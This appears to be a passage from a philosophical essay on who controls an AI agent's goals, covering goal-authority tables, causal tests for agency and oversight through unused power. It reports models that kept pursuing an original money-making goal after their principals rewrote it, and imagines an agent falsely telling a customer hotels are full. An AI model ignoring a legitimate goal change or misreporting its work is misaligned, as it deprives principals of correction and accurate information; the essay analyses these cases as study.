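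Ferreira's theory is more useful for deciding who should answer for an agent's behaviour than for deciding whether the agent controls itself. One of his examples of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, which may be unable to do anything except play. An employee may control her own behaviour even though she has a principal.

### Permission and ability in five cases

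In an experiment, Menon and colleagues let each agent spend 15 rounds making money, then rewrote its original instructions so that its goal was to cut emissions. They had every right to change the goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on making money. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before answering usually switched. The agents received no separate message about the change, so the ones that carried on may have failed to detect it rather than resisted it. Either way, rewriting the instructions wasn't enough to change their goal.

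The same questions have different answers in other systems:

| System | Who set its final goal? | Who or what sets subgoals? | Who may change the goal? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | The resident | Nothing, if it only switches the furnace on and off | The resident | Anyone who can reach the dial |
| Probe out of contact | The mission team | The probe | The mission team | Nobody outside it, until contact returns |
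| Employee, for a task at work | Her employer | Mostly the employee | Her employer, within the contract | Her employer, if she cooperates; she can also refuse or resign |
| AI agent under a revocable mandate | Its principal | The agent | Its principal | Its principal, if the agent responds; perhaps also an intruder |
| AI agent that its builder has released | Its builder | The agent | Nobody has retained authority to do so | The agent, if it can revise its goals; perhaps anyone with access to its files |

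The column for final goals treats each task separately. The employee, like the baker with his rye loaf, may be doing the task for the money, so her employer's control depends on her cooperation. He can tell her to work on a different report, but he can't make her want to work on it.

The last row leaves out the owner's power to switch the agent off, because stopping a system doesn't give it another goal. A builder who has released an agent but still owns it is much like someone who can only pull a train's emergency brake, who has some control over the train but can't take it to another station. If the builder secretly keeps the password to the agent's files, she can still change its goals, although she has given up the right to.

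### Testing what responds to a change

It may be possible to answer some of these questions by experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends to only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. Its chances of reaching the cheese are:

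- If it tries to go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- If it tries to go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore try to go right. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and it should try to go left even though the cheese is probably still on the right. If the mouse learns about the ice and changes direction, its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if somebody widened the pipe.

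Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater now cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. A system that has finished reinforcement learning is often in the same position, because it would behave differently only if somebody retrained it.

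Defenders of the origin view can cite this result. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the test can also show where adaptation happens now. If somebody rewires a kettle so that "off" boils the water, a capable tea-making robot will notice and press "off". If a heater starts blowing cold air, its thermostat won't adapt, and if the thermostat's designers have retired, the resident will have to call an engineer. So a system's origin can explain its behaviour without showing what would respond if something changed today.

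*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because its results depend on how someone draws the causal model. The method can find an agent in one model but not in another that describes essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no test for agents. This should suit borderline cases better, though a high score wouldn't show who has authority over a system or whether the system could give up its goal.

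In 2026, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposed another kind of test, which intervenes on the goal itself to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. The paper connects this to the question of who should be responsible for what a system does.

A test of this kind on the travel firm's agent might go as follows:

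1. Change "Florence" to "Rome" in the agent's notes and see whether it starts looking for hotels in Rome. If it does, the notes were guiding its search.
2. See whether it later changes the notes back. If it does, it must have another record of the goal, perhaps the customer's original message.
3. Change that message too, and see whether the agent still returns to Florence.
4. List everyone who is able to edit the records that made a difference.

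The firm would learn from the last step who can change the goal, and these may not be the people entitled to change it. The test can't show whether an agent that changes the notes back is protecting its own goal or the customer's. To find out, the firm would need the customer herself to ask for Rome, in a way the agent could recognise as coming from her.

### A power that nobody uses

One objection to the alternative view is that a power nobody uses isn't control. Someone might be able to switch off a household robot but go years without thinking about it. It would be strange to say that she controls the robot all that time just because she could switch it off.

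But a power can sometimes give control even when it isn't used. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson because the learner is driving well, but she is still watching the road and would brake if he failed to. If she fell asleep, she would still have the pedal but no control. Her control depends on whether she would notice a problem and act in time, not on how often she acts. Shen and colleagues' watcher also left the agents alone most of the time.

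The customer also needs accurate information. If she learns about her trip only from the agent's reports, the agent can influence when she uses her power to cancel it. Suppose the agent tells her that every hotel in Rome is full, when it hasn't looked. She may stay with Florence even though she could have changed the destination with one message. She still has the permission and ability to change it, but the false report has made them much less useful.

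Unused power can still matter for freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so whenever he liked. That seems right about freedom, but it doesn't mean the master directs what the slave does each day. Likewise, a robot could control how it makes the tea even if its owner could interfere at any time.

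### Systems that nobody controls

The alternative view also works poorly for systems whose goals nobody can change. A probe out of contact can correct its course, deal with faults and choose what to photograph. If it can't revise its mission, the view implies that nothing controls it, even though it steers itself well. Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which requires setting goals and reliably achieving them, accounts better for this steering. The alternative view works better for control over which goals a system has than for control over how it pursues them.

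Sometimes nobody is in control. If a lorry's brakes fail on a hill while the driver is out of the cab, he no longer controls it, but the lorry hasn't taken over. The agent whose record no longer mentions the wheelchair is a more complicated example. It controls its search for hotels, but until somebody notices the mistake, nobody controls whether the search serves the customer.

So the absence of an outside controller isn't evidence that a system governs its own goals. Dennett's robot may be free of its owner and still be unable to question its loyalty to the alliance. To govern its goals, it would need to notice that the alliance now endangers the person it joined the alliance to protect, weigh that against whatever else it has come to value, and be able to leave.
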